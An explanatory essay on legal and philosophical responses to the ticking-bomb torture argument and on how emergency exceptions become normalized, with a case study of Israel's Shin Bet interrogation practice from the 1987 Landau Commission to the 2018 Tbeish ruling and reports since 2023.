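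Lawyers try to avoid this result by distinguishing a justification, which makes an act right, from an excuse, which leaves it wrong but spares the person blame. The distinction also matters under the Convention, which does not allow any emergency to justify torture. The German criminal lawyer Kai Ambos argues that no law may relax the ban in advance, but that investigators need not always be criminally liable afterwards if their duty to respect the suspect's dignity conflicted with their duty to protect the people in danger. It is less clear whether the Convention allows even an excuse, because a state that regularly excused its torturers would in practice have no ban.

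### Breaking the ban openly

Under Oren Gross's 2004 proposal for official disobedience, no judge or minister may authorize torture, and an official who breaks the ban must disclose what he did and accept the consequences. The public then decides whether to ratify the act, for example through a prosecutor's decision not to charge him, a jury's acquittal or a presidential pardon. In 1978, Shue had already compared the torturer to someone who commits civil disobedience.

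Officials cannot know beforehand whether the public will forgive them, and Gross intends this uncertainty to deter them from acting unless the danger is extraordinary. Froomkin (2004), in *Oren Gross on Torture*, reprints Gross's conclusion, which quotes the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish: "The answer is of course yes, that's the point." Gross admits that he may be trying to have it both ways, since he supports an absolute ban partly because officials will not treat it as absolute. He says he at least exposes the difficulty. Richard Posner would also keep the ban and leave it unenforced in extreme cases, but he does not require the official to tell anyone.

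The van driver's interrogator would have to tell the public what he did without any result to justify it. He might win some sympathy if the informer had seemed reliable, but he should expect a conviction. The proposal depends on his speaking up, yet he has good reason to keep quiet. General Paul Aussaresses, who supervised torture in Algeria and described it in a book decades later, is a discouraging example. According to Dershowitz, France prosecuted him for revealing and defending the torture, not for carrying it out.

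Posner and Vermeule expect official disobedience to undermine itself. If officials learn that the public usually forgives, they will treat forgiveness as part of the law, and the ban will lose its force. A reader of Froomkin's post made the same point about pardons. Another asked how the public could judge a case when the most important evidence, such as the reasons for suspecting the captive, would probably be secret. Froomkin broadly agreed with Gross but worried about his closing remark that most of us hope officials will do whatever it takes in a catastrophe. An official who believes that has less reason to fear the public's judgment than the proposal requires.

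### Punishing every torturer

Kleinig would keep the absolute ban and prosecute torture as a serious crime even in a genuine emergency. After a conviction, the judge could ask why the official did it, whether he considered alternatives, whether he reported it or covered it up, whether he took responsibility or made others act for him, and how he feels about it now. None of these questions concerns what the captive knew. The van driver's interrogator might therefore get the same sentence as an equally careful colleague who found the bomb, which partly answers Dershowitz's complaint about luck.

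In *The ticking bomb problem* (2004), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, argues that a torturer should turn himself in at once and plead guilty. He reasons that any danger grave enough to justify torture also obliges the torturer to lose his job and go to jail. A court could reduce the sentence if the torturer had confessed voluntarily and proved that the danger was urgent, but he would still spend some time in prison. If he had not confessed, Quiggin would not let him mention mitigating circumstances at all.

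Readers objected that juries would refuse to convict a man who had saved lives. A guilty plea avoids this because no jury votes on it, but a torturer who doubts that he deserves prison can plead not guilty and hope that the jury acquits him. Other readers asked how it could be right to punish someone for doing what he ought to have done. Walzer would answer that the politician who ordered the torture still committed a crime. Kleinig answers that the ban should hold as a matter of policy, even if one official had good reasons.

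Daschner's conviction came close to this design, although the European Court thought his fine too light. The design works only if the reduced sentence is still a real punishment, because too much mitigation can amount to forgiveness.

### What an exception does to the rest of the law

While the objections so far concern what officials would do, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is more concerned about how an exception would affect other laws. In *Torture and Positive Law*, Waldron (2004) calls the ban on torture a legal archetype, a rule that stands for a principle much wider than itself, in this case that the law does not work through brutality. This principle also covers beatings in custody, cruel punishments and forced confessions, and judges and lawyers look to the ban on torture when they decide how to treat these lesser cases.

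In 1952, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man whose stomach California police had ordered pumped against his will to recover two capsules of morphine. Justice Felix Frankfurter did not call this torture, but he wrote that the method shocked the conscience and was "too close to the rack and the screw". Parry, in *Torture warrants and the rule of law*, recalls that Dershowitz used Frankfurter's test in 2001 when he asked whether a judge could issue a torture warrant. A court that said yes would have undermined the test, which depends on everyone agreeing that the rack is out of the question. If judges sometimes authorized needles under the fingernails, a prosecutor could defend the stomach pump as milder than something the courts already allow.

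Thaler (2016), in *A Pragmatist Defence of the Ban on Torture*, defends a ban without exceptions, though he does not believe in moral absolutes. He treats the ban as a constitutive rule, one that helps define a practice, as the rules for moving the pieces help define chess. He draws on Richard Rorty's point that people can admit they might be mistaken about a rule without agreeing to suspend it in an emergency. A legislature can therefore refuse to allow exceptions even if its members are unsure about the philosophy behind the ban.

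As *Heaven* points out, Waldron's argument is about law and leaves open whether an official might be morally justified in torturing someone, so it is not an objection to Quiggin or Kleinig, who would leave the law as it is. It counts most against warrants and regulation, because both make some torture lawful. It also counts against a necessity defence if courts treat necessity as a justification and not merely an excuse.

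Dershowitz replies that the law has already suffered this damage. A state that forbids torture but secretly practises it follows what the Israeli commission called the way of "the hypocrites", and Dershowitz thinks this teaches officials that they can ignore any law in an emergency. Gross similarly warns that the public will see the legal system as either utopian or hypocritical. They are right that a ban can be damaged even without a formal exception. If everyone knows that interrogators torture prisoners and nobody is charged, judges will find it harder to say that the law rejects brutality.

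Justice Robert Jackson thought open approval was worse. In his 1944 dissent in *Korematsu*, the case about the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, he argued that an unlawful military order would probably last no longer than the emergency, but a judgment upholding it would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need. Dershowitz answers that open approval made *Korematsu* infamous, and that leaving the order unreviewed would have set a more dangerous precedent. He was right about the decision's reputation, but the Supreme Court took 74 years, until 2018, to say that it had been wrong from the day it was made, and the people it had failed to protect had to live with the result.

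If the interrogator secretly broke a ban on torture, the van driver can report a crime, and a later government can prosecute it even if the present one will not. If the interrogator had a valid warrant, there may be no crime to report. The ban has this advantage only if somebody eventually enforces it.

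## How an exception becomes routine

The people who designed torture warrants, necessity defences and official disobedience meant them for emergencies and expected interrogators to use them rarely. Critics such as Richard Posner expect torture to become regular once the law accepts it. Testing either prediction requires a definition of "regular", because a government might torture often without relaxing its standards, or rarely after abandoning them.

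### What normalization is

Normalization is the process by which conduct first allowed as an exception becomes expected, staffed and routine. The conduct is expected when officials plan on it before an emergency begins, staffed when it is part of somebody's job, and routine when officials can do it without showing that the facts that excused the first case are present again. The earlier cases must also help explain the later ones. If the danger alone explains why officials keep acting this way, the conduct has not been normalized.

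Suppose a hospital lets surgeons operate without consent on patients who are unconscious and would otherwise die. Surgeons use the exception 300 times in a year, and every patient meets both conditions. They are using it often, but its conditions have not changed. If a war fills the wards with such patients for six years, the surgeons are justified in using it for six years. Normalization begins when a surgeon operates on a drowsy patient without asking him. Because nobody objects, a colleague later does the same to a patient who is wide awake but would take an hour to persuade.

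The age of an emergency measure is poor evidence that officials have come to treat it as routine. Rakove (2003) argues in *The Constitution in Crisis Times* that terrorism is a persistent condition and not a war in the traditional sense. If he is right, the danger will not end with a surrender, and some measures against it may have to last for decades.

A practice can become normal and still be worth having. American airports began screening every passenger in January 1973, after a series of hijackings, and few travellers want the screening to stop. The danger of normalization is that people stop asking whether the original reasons still hold. This matters most when a practice gravely harms someone each time it is used, because each use needs a good reason.

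A slippery slope argument, by contrast, is a prediction about where a first step will lead. The American law professor Frederick Schauer gave an influential account of such arguments in 1985. He called the tolerable decision under discussion the "instant case" and the intolerable later result the "danger case", as *The Role of Slippery Slope Arguments* explains. Volokh's broad definition in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* covers any decision you might like that makes other people materially more likely to make one you oppose. Someone might predict normalization this way, but it can also happen without anyone predicting it.

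Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, distinguish a slippery slope argument from the slide it predicts. If a warning persuades people to refuse the first step, the slide won't happen, so its absence doesn't show that the warning was foolish. They also answer the objection that a sensible person can accept the first case and refuse the later, dangerous one. The person who has to refuse is often somebody else, and the first decision may have made refusing harder. Volokh similarly says that the question is whether later judges, legislators and voters are likely to draw a line between the two cases, rather than whether we can.

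### Each approved case becomes the benchmark for the next

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger on its last flight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and recommended flying again. When later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with the damage the shuttle had already survived, instead of with the design, which allowed no damage. On 28 January 1986, an unusually cold morning, a joint on Challenger failed and seven astronauts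 died.

Vaughan found that people mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find managers knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. Each decision looked reasonable to anyone who accepted the one before. Her study shows that a standard can collapse without anyone deciding to abandon it, but because she started from a disaster, we can't use it to estimate how often organizations relax a standard in this way without harm.

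Rizzo and Whitman describe something similar among judges. A judge who pities a defendant may want to make an exception to a strict rule but worry about looking like a renegade. Only the most soft-hearted judge will make the first exception. The next judge needs less courage because he or she can cite the first, and eventually ordinary judges can make exceptions while claiming to follow precedent. The courts then enforce the rule less strictly than most of those judges would have wanted at the start.

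Small steps also attract little opposition. Volokh points out that voters have limited time for politics, that reporters would rather cover something new than the sixth or seventh step in a series, and that people who fight every minor change look like extremists. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of part of his article, describes what he calls the is-ought heuristic, in which people infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound. A permission can therefore gain support just by staying in force.

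Governments may come to invoke emergency powers for less serious emergencies and also ask for greater powers. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) compares emergency powers to a medicine that needs ever larger doses. In a first crisis, a government compares its new powers with ordinary law. In the next crisis, it starts from the powers it had last time, which now seem too weak, and the new powers it adds make the old ones look moderate. Gross quotes the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's warning of a "downward cycle", in which each successful attack brings repressive laws, the laws fail to stop the next attack, and the public demands harsher ones.

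### How far ten small steps can go

Imagine that judges first approve torture to stop a bomb that would kill 100,000 people. They then approve any case that is at least 80 per cent as grave as the least serious one so far approved, because it seems similar enough. If officials keep bringing the least serious case that will pass, the threshold after *n* steps is

100,000 × 0.8ⁿ.

Suppose an exception is first allowed in order to save 100,000 people, and each later judge accepts a case with a fifth fewer lives at stake. The number falls to 80,000 after one step, 51,200 after three, and about 10,700 after ten, which is 11 per cent of the original. After 52 steps it is less than one person, although no judge accepted a large change. If the required strength of evidence also fell by a fifth at each step, the expected number of lives saved would fall to about 1 per cent of the original after ten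 steps.

The threshold falls only because of how the judges use earlier decisions. A later case with a million lives at stake does not raise it, because officials can still cite the smaller case. Refusals don't raise it either, because the judges don't treat them as precedents. If they did, the threshold would settle above 60,000 after a refusal at that number. Rizzo and Whitman argue more generally that precedent can restrain exceptions as well as encourage them, depending on which decisions count.

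The simplest way to stop the threshold from falling is to compare every case with the first, which would keep it from ever dropping below 80,000. A fixed minimum of 50,000 would also stop it, after three steps, but advocates would soon ask why 49,000 lives were not enough. Rizzo and Whitman warn that people who lose an argument about applying a rule can often turn it into an argument about what the rule should be. Putting the minimum in a constitution, or requiring a supermajority to change it, makes that harder. The American voting age of eighteen is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't get lowered a month at a time, because changing it would take a constitutional amendment.

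Another remedy is to assign a burden of proof. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a presumption that a defendant with an IQ of 70 or below is intellectually disabled and so cannot be executed. A prosecutor who argues only that 70 is hardly different from 71 loses, because he has not shown that the defendant falls on the other side of the line. A judge could likewise refuse an interrogator whose only argument is that his case resembles the last one.

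Rizzo and Whitman add that an occasional exception can protect a rule, because people are less eager to change a rule that allows an exception in a very hard case. Gross handles emergencies outside the law partly for this reason. But the exception protects the rule only if it sets no precedent, and it is hard to keep a decision from influencing people who know about it.

The slide is not inevitable even without these safeguards. Somebody has to want each weaker case approved, and a judge has to agree each time. If each of the ten steps had an independent 10 per cent chance of being refused, and a single refusal ended the process, all ten would be approved only about 35 per cent of the time.

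### How categories stretch

Governments often win support for an emergency power by promising to use it only on certain people or in certain places. In *Misguided Response*, Gross uses the term "assumption of separation" for the belief that governments can keep counter-terrorism measures apart from ordinary law. This belief reassures people who expect the measures to affect only foreigners or terrorists.

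Gross's fullest example is the right to silence in Britain. In August 1988 a bomb in Northern Ireland killed eight soldiers on a bus. The government responded with several measures, including one that let courts draw conclusions from a suspect's silence. Ministers defended it as a way to fight terrorists, but the order that Parliament approved covered every criminal suspect in Northern Ireland. In 1994 Parliament copied the provisions almost word for word into the law of England and Wales. Opposition was stronger this time, but Gross thinks it came too late, because people had grown used to thinking of the right as not essential.

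The sequence fits normalization well, but it does not prove that the Northern Irish order caused the English law. Gross mentions in his notes that politicians had complained in the early 1970s that professional criminals were abusing the right to silence, so England might have restricted that right without the order. Volokh had hoped to include detailed case studies in his article but left them out because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another.

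Emergency powers can also spread to problems unrelated to the original danger. Israeli governments rarely issued emergency regulations until the war of October 1973, but from 1974 they used them almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary policy. One scholar whom Gross cites found that ordering strikers back to work had a "narcotic effect" on officials, who could avoid negotiating. In the United States, an 1861 law for supplying the army with feed and forage helped pay for operations in Cambodia more than a century later.

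According to a study by Walsh, which Gross summarizes, the police in Ireland stretched their emergency powers while still fighting terrorism, and judges and the public accepted this. The police then used the same powers against ordinary criminals, and in 1984 the legislature wrote them into the ordinary criminal law with hardly any debate.

Governments can also avoid a ban by narrowing what it covers. Scheppele notes that technical disputes over who formally held a prisoner and who controlled the territory obstructed efforts to apply American law to some harsh interrogations abroad.

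### Jobs, secrecy and people who have taken part

A permanent practice needs permanent staff, as Shue and Wolfendale argued about torturers, and the staff come to have an interest in keeping it. A manager whose budget depends on an emergency programme will probably notice new threats sooner than he notices that the old one has gone. He need not be cynical, since looking for threats is his job. Emergencies also create whole departments. As Gross was finishing his article, Congress approved the Department of Homeland Security, part of the largest reorganization of the American government in fifty years. He observes that such changes may last long after the crisis that prompted them.

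Secrecy allows mistakes to continue because the people who would object do not know about them. After September 2001, the Patriot Act let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations. In 2006 the secret surveillance court accepted that the records of nearly all telephone calls in the United States were relevant to such investigations. Telephone customers could not challenge this interpretation because they did not know about it. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013, and within two years a federal appeals court had ruled it unlawful and Congress had ended bulk collection. That it was corrected so quickly suggests that the programme had lasted largely because it was secret.

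Information can fail to reach the people who need it even when nobody deliberately hides it. Vaughan found that NASA's own structure had this effect. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but the senior officials who made the final decision did not hear about the argument.

People also find it hard to condemn a practice they have approved. The same engineers had helped to justify earlier flights with damaged rings, and their old analyses now counted against them. An official who has authorized torture has a stronger reason to keep believing it was necessary, because otherwise he has committed a serious crime.

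People who opposed emergency powers can change their minds once they govern. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations that amounted almost to martial law, and the Jewish community denounced them. Israel kept the regulations after independence. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi, tyrannical and immoral. When he became prime minister, his government reformed the rules on detention but said that a state under siege could not give up special measures altogether. Gross wrote in 2003 that almost all of the regulations were still in force.

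### Schmitt and Agamben

Some political theorists doubt that law can govern emergencies at all. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, began *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as the person who decides on the exception. He argued that no legal code can list in advance every danger to the state or every measure the state may need, so someone must decide whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.

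Schmitt is right that no list of emergencies can be complete, but that does not mean one person must have unlimited power. In the Roman Republic, a dictator did not declare the emergency himself, and the consuls appointed him, normally for no more than six months. Schmitt could reply that a ruler will ignore such limits in a real crisis. Some do, but when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, the National Assembly voted within hours to end it, and he lifted it before morning.

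The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in *State of Exception* (2003) that suspending the law to deal with an emergency had become the dominant way of governing, in democracies as well as dictatorships. One of his examples was President Bush's November 2001 order on detaining foreign terrorist suspects and trying them before military commissions. Agamben thought such prisoners had lost any clear legal status but remained completely subject to the state's power.

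This describes Guantánamo fairly well, but it does not show that the exception has become the rule. Agamben interprets striking cases and does not compare them with emergencies that ended. He also says little about why a particular government would keep or give up a particular power, which we need to understand to judge whether torture would spread once permitted.

### Is there a ratchet?

If emergency powers worked like a ratchet, which turns only one way, each crisis would leave the government with more power than it had before. *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, summarizes researcher Luke Kemp's related argument that politicians tend to seek more power during a crisis. This "stomp reflex" may explain why so many exceptions begin, but a government that seizes power in a panic might still give it back.

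Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who would regulate torture like police shootings, deny that any general ratchet exists. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they point out that the United States went through a civil war, two world wars and the Cold War without a steady loss of liberty. Americans had more freedom of speech in 2000 than in 1917. They also ask why the mechanism should work in only one direction. If people get used to emergency powers, they should also get used to peace, and a notorious abuse may make them more protective of their rights. Even a lasting change might be an improvement that only a crisis made politically possible.

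Volokh, who takes slippery slopes seriously, accepts that a first step can provoke resistance. Registering guns might make it easier to confiscate them later, but it might also energize the groups that oppose gun control.

Several emergency measures did end. Britain issued identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure and kept them after 1945. By then the police were routinely demanding them from motorists. Clarence Willcock refused to show his, and the judges who heard his case in 1951 upheld his conviction but criticized the practice. One of them, whom Gross quotes, warned against letting the emergency become "a sort of statutory fiction". The government abolished the cards in 1952. Britain also began interning suspected terrorists without trial in Northern Ireland in 1971 and stopped in 1975.

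Other measures stayed in force after their first justification had gone. In November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Britain enacted the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The police could now hold a terrorist suspect for up to seven days without charge if the Home Secretary agreed. The Act was supposed to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the Act until 2000, when it passed a permanent law, two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland. Parliament then raised the limit on detention to 14 days in 2003 and 28 in 2006. But it refused the government's request for 90 days, and in 2011 the limit went back to 14.

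France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, which killed 130 people. Within weeks the police had used it to put climate activists under house arrest before a United Nations conference. President Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that he would let the emergency expire, but that evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament extended the emergency six times in all, and it ended on 1 November 2017. By then a new law had written milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law, including house searches and restrictions on where suspects could go. These provisions were due to expire in 2020, but Parliament extended them and made them permanent in 2021.

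In the United States, a Senate committee found in 1973 that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely. Under the act, the president must renew each emergency every year to keep it in force. At the beginning of 2026 about fifty were in force, the oldest dating from November 1979, when Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Most of these emergencies authorize economic sanctions against particular foreign governments or groups, so their number is a poor measure of freedom at home. Presidents and Congress do end some emergencies, including the one over Covid-19 in 2023.

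In 2003 Gross doubted whether the Patriot Act's expiry dates would make much difference, and the results were mixed. Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent in 2006, but the legal authority for the telephone records programme lapsed in 2020.

These cases refute the idea of a universal ratchet, but they don't show how often emergency powers last, because writers on both sides choose their examples. A fair test would record what became of every emergency measure a country adopted over several decades. The evidence suggests that governments often keep part of an emergency power in a milder or narrower form, so looking only at whether an emergency has officially ended understates how much of the power survives.

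Posner and Vermeule's argument also concerns the legal system as a whole. A country can become freer overall while one agency grows used to a harmful practice. Identity cards affected every motorist, and anyone could complain about them. Torture happens in secret, usually to people with little political influence, so it is much less likely to provoke the public reaction that Posner and Vermeule rely on.

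### Telling normalization from justified continuation

Someone who suspects that an exception has become routine can look for the following signs.

| What to observe | If continuation is justified | If officials have normalized it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger declines | They use the measure less | They use it as much as before, or more |
| An official asks to use it | He presents evidence about this case | He relies on its similarity to earlier cases |
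| The range of uses | It stays with the original danger | It spreads to other problems |
| A less harmful method becomes available | They switch to it | They keep the old one |
| The measure is about to expire | The government must show that it is still necessary | Opponents must show that it is not |
| A serious mistake comes to light | They tighten the rules | They change the rules to permit what happened |

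Britain's identity cards stopped serving their wartime purpose long before they were abolished, since checking a motorist's card in 1950 had nothing to do with the war. The 1974 terrorism law is harder to classify. Bombings continued for more than twenty years, which justified some special powers during that time. The move to a permanent law after the peace agreement looks more like normalization, although ministers could cite the threat from dissident republican groups and from terrorism abroad.

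A decline in attacks doesn't show whether a measure is still needed, because the measure may have caused the decline. The best evidence would come from suspending it in some places, or for some kinds of case, and seeing whether attacks increased. Few governments would take that risk during a terrorist campaign. Governments can still record what each use of the measure achieved, what else they tried and how often they were wrong, and let someone outside the agency that uses it examine the records. If an agency keeps no such records, its claim that the danger still justifies the practice deserves little weight.

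## Israel: an exception from 1987 to the present

Interrogators from Israel's General Security Service, usually known as the Shin Bet, used force for years before the government formally permitted it, and they lied about it in court. The service, now officially called the Israel Security Agency, questions people suspected of terrorism. In May 1987 the Supreme Court cleared an army officer, Izzat Nafsu, of treason. A military court had convicted him on a confession that Shin Bet men had forced out of him and then defended with false testimony. The government appointed three people, led by the retired judge Moshe Landau, to examine the service's methods.

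The Landau Commission (1987) published its report in October 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), it condemned interrogators for regularly committing perjury but condoned "a moderate amount of physical pressure" when other methods failed. The Commission relied on the necessity defence in Israeli criminal law and on a ticking bomb argument. It asked what difference it makes whether a bomb will explode in five minutes or five days once its clock is running. But five days would allow time for other methods.

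In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court of Israel summarized the limits that the Commission had set. The pressure had to be proportionate to the danger and could not amount to torture or abuse. The Commission put the detailed rules in a secret second part of its report, and the government approved them. The Commission quoted the article of the Fourth Geneva Convention that forbids physical or moral coercion of protected persons, but it was convinced that its conclusions were compatible with international law.

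Israelis at first applauded the Landau Commission's report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Critics Find Lapses in Report on Shin Bet*, they grew uneasy once they had read all 88 pages, which critics thought dwelt on perjury at the expense of torture. In his 1989 paper *The Landau Commission Report*, the criminal lawyer Mordechai Kremnitzer identified the main legal problem, which was that the Commission had used a defence for past acts to license future ones.

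### How many people it affected

Under this licence, a committee of ministers approved interrogation rules that specified how senior an officer had to be to authorize each method. In the harshest method, shaking, an interrogator gripped the suspect's upper body and shook it so that his head swung back and forth. In the "Shabach" position, a suspect sat for hours on a low chair that tilted forward, with his hands tied behind him, a sack over his head and loud music playing.

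The government told the Supreme Court that interrogators used physical means only in very extreme cases and as a last resort. Human rights groups described much wider use. In 1994 Human Rights Watch estimated that Israeli interrogators, from both the army and the Shin Bet, had tortured or severely ill-treated tens of thousands of Palestinians during the uprising that began in December 1987. In 1998 the Israeli group B'Tselem estimated that the Shin Bet interrogated between 1,000 and 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85 per cent of them, or at least 850 people.

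These organizations opposed the practice, and they were counting methods that the government denied were torture. But Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin also gave a large number in July 1995, a few months after a prisoner named Abd al-Samad Harizat died from being shaken. Rabin said that interrogators had shaken 8,000 detainees. The figure helped the government argue that shaking rarely killed anyone, but it weakened the argument that shaking was a last resort. Even if it covered all eight years since the Landau report, it averages about 1,000 people a year for the harshest method in the rules.

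Many of these people probably knew nothing about any bomb. B'Tselem (1992) reported that none of the 41 former detainees it had interviewed was guilty, or even suspected, of the kind of terrorism the Landau Commission had in mind. The interviewees were not a random sample, so we cannot infer what share of all detainees were innocent, but their cases show that the practice had spread well beyond suspected bombers within five years.

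The limits on severity were also hard to enforce. Mustafa Akawi died under interrogation on 4 February 1992. According to Human Rights Watch, his interrogators freely admitted that they had left him handcuffed and hooded in a bitterly cold corridor for at least several hours and beaten him at least once. Israeli officials and human rights groups disagreed more about whether to call this torture than about what had happened.

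For years the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether the interrogation methods were legal. When a detainee petitioned, the government usually declared that it was not using physical means on him, and he withdrew the petition. In the *Hamdan* case in 1996, the Court lifted a temporary order that had protected a detainee from physical pressure, but said it took no position on the methods. The following year the UN Committee against Torture, which monitors compliance with the Convention against Torture, objected that the decision let the practices continue and gave them legitimacy. It acknowledged Israel's "terrible dilemma" but said the Convention did not allow exceptional circumstances to justify torture.

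### What the Court banned in 1999

On 6 September 1999, nine judges decided seven petitions together in HCJ 5100/94. They had asked the petitioners whether a ticking bomb would justify physical force. Some answered that nothing could. Others said that even if it could, interrogators were using force when there was no bomb, and that this was reason enough to ban force altogether.

President Aharon Barak's judgment held that no statute gave Shin Bet interrogators more power than ordinary police officers, so they could conduct only a fair and reasonable interrogation. They therefore could not shake a suspect, make him crouch on the tips of his toes or put him in the Shabach position. They could question a suspect long enough that he lost sleep, but could not keep him awake in order to break him. The judges did not decide whether any of these methods was torture.

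The government argued that the necessity defence gave interrogators the authority they needed. It reasoned that if an act is not a crime in an emergency, a superior may tell his staff when to do it. The Supreme Court rejected this, as Dershowitz does, because the defence covers only improvised reactions to unforeseen events. An agency that expects the same situation to recur needs general rules made in advance. Acquitting an interrogator does not authorise his employer to order the act, and in a democracy only the legislature can make rules that infringe human rights.

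Barak left the Knesset, Israel's parliament, free to pass a law authorizing physical means, provided the law met constitutional standards. An interrogator who used force without authority could still plead necessity if charged, and the Attorney General could draw up guidelines on when not to prosecute.

The judges accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the defence might apply even if the bomb would not explode for days or weeks, so long as the danger was certain and there was no other way to prevent it. Justice Yaakov Kedmi alone wanted to suspend the ruling for a year, so that the Attorney General could approve exceptional methods in genuine ticking bomb cases while the Knesset considered the matter.

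### Necessity interrogations

The Shin Bet cancelled its old system of permissions at once and told its interrogators that they had no authority to use physical pressure, but that they might still have a defence if they did. On 28 October 1999, seven weeks after the judgment, Attorney General Elyakim Rubinstein published his guidelines on prosecution. They required a concrete danger, and routine intelligence gathering did not qualify. He would consider which superiors had approved the act when deciding whether to prosecute, and he suggested that the agency write its own rules for "consultation and permissions".

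Interrogators and lawyers began to use the term "necessity interrogations", although officially nobody could authorize them. In July 2002 a Shin Bet source told the newspaper *Haaretz* that the service had used exceptional methods on ninety Palestinians since the judgment. That is about 32 a year, compared with B'Tselem's estimate of at least 850 a year before the judgment. If both figures are roughly right, the number fell by more than 95 per cent. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the leading petition, disputed this. In 2003 it estimated that hundreds of Palestinians a month suffered some degree of torture or other ill-treatment, a much broader category than the Shin Bet's.

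Human rights groups asked the Supreme Court to hold the government in contempt for violating the 1999 judgment. According to HaMoked's *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel et al. v. Government of Israel* (2009), the judges doubted the claim and rejected the application.

Interrogators also used the exception on Jewish suspects. After arsonists killed three members of a Palestinian family in the village of Duma in July 2015, the Shin Bet conducted a necessity interrogation of Amiram Ben-Uliel, a settler, saying that it feared further attacks. He confessed to the arson. A district court excluded what he said under pressure and shortly afterwards, but admitted a confession he made about a day and a half later, and convicted him of murder in 2020. The Shin Bet may have sincerely wanted to prevent another attack, but the interrogation also helped to solve a crime that had already happened.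 The Jerusalem Post's *What does ‘ticking bomb’ mean when it comes to Shin Bet interrogations?* asks whether the service used pressure to solve past crimes, or against threats that were general or far in the future.

### Tbeish and the date that nobody knew

In September 2012, the Shin Bet began to suspect that Firas Tbeish, who had been detained without trial for ten months, knew where a Hamas cell kept more than ten weapons. Interrogators questioned him for about a week and then used what the government calls "special means" on 18 and 21 September. He revealed where weapons were hidden, and his information helped them question another man, who admitted planning a kidnapping. Tbeish said that the interrogators had punched him, shaken him until he lost consciousness and bent him backwards over a chair. The interrogators admitted using special means but denied most of his account.

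In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the Supreme Court of Israel upheld the decision not to open a criminal investigation. The government had described the special means to the judges in a closed hearing, without Tbeish or his lawyers, and the public still does not know what those means were. The judges accepted the finding that he had not been tortured. His case had weaknesses, since he had added to his account over time and refused a polygraph test.

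Nobody knew when the cell would attack, or exactly what it was planning. Justice Yosef Elron held that this did not matter, because only the interrogator's act has to be immediate and the intention to use the hidden weapons was enough. Justice Isaac Amit agreed with the result but conceded that this was not "a classic 'ticking bomb' that may explode any minute". The Landau Commission had considered a bomb due to explode in five days, and the judges in 1999 had accepted a few weeks if the danger was certain. By 2018 the defence covered a cache of weapons and an attack with no known date. Elron reached this result by applying the 1999 judgment, an example of the gradual lowering of a threshold described earlier.

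Tbeish and the Public Committee also challenged the Shin Bet's internal guidelines. They argued that an interrogator who consults his superiors and hears from them that special means are immediately required no longer seems to be improvising. The government replied that superiors could give an opinion and impose restrictions but could not authorize force. Justice David Mintz admitted that the objection "has its attraction", but the judges thought that consulting experienced officers would protect suspects from rash decisions.

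A superior may well stop an overeager interrogator. But if he can tell the interrogator that the conditions are met, under written rules that the Attorney General has seen, his opinion largely serves as an authorization. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on security law, concludes that the exception seems to negate the rule.

### Complaints against interrogators

By the early 2020s, the Public Committee had counted more than 1,300 complaints against Shin Bet interrogators since 2001. Prosecutors had opened a handful of criminal investigations and charged no one. Some complaints are surely false or exaggerated, and a prisoner facing trial has a motive to say his confession was forced. Even if only one complaint in a hundred were well founded, that would be at least 13 cases.

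Part of the explanation is that an inspector examines each complaint before it can reach the police. The inspector makes a recommendation, and a senior prosecutor decides whether to go further. The inspector used to be a Shin Bet employee and now works for the Ministry of Justice. The necessity defence can end a case at this stage, even when interrogators admit using force, so no court hears the evidence against them.

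The process is also slow. Tbeish complained in April 2013, but the inspector did not meet him until August 2014 or question his interrogators until January 2016. By then the doctor who had examined him had died. The judges held it against Tbeish that he could not remember the details when the inspector met him. The State of Israel's *Sixth periodic report submitted by Israel under article 19 of the Convention* (2021) states that officials should now normally take a complainant's statement within 48 hours, and that the inspector's team consists of three investigators, an administrator and three students.

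### Since October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies killed more than 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages, many of whom they tortured. Israel then detained thousands of Palestinians from Gaza. In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture reviewed Israel's record. Its rapporteur, Peter Vedel Kessing, said the committee had received many reports of systematic torture, at an unprecedented level, according to UN Geneva's summary of the meeting, *Experts of the Committee against Torture Commend Israel’s Initiative for Frontline Mental Health Professionals* (2025). Former detainees had described severe beatings, electric shocks, waterboarding, starvation and threats of rape. An Israeli doctor had reported that two detainees lost limbs because of shackling, and called this a "routine event".

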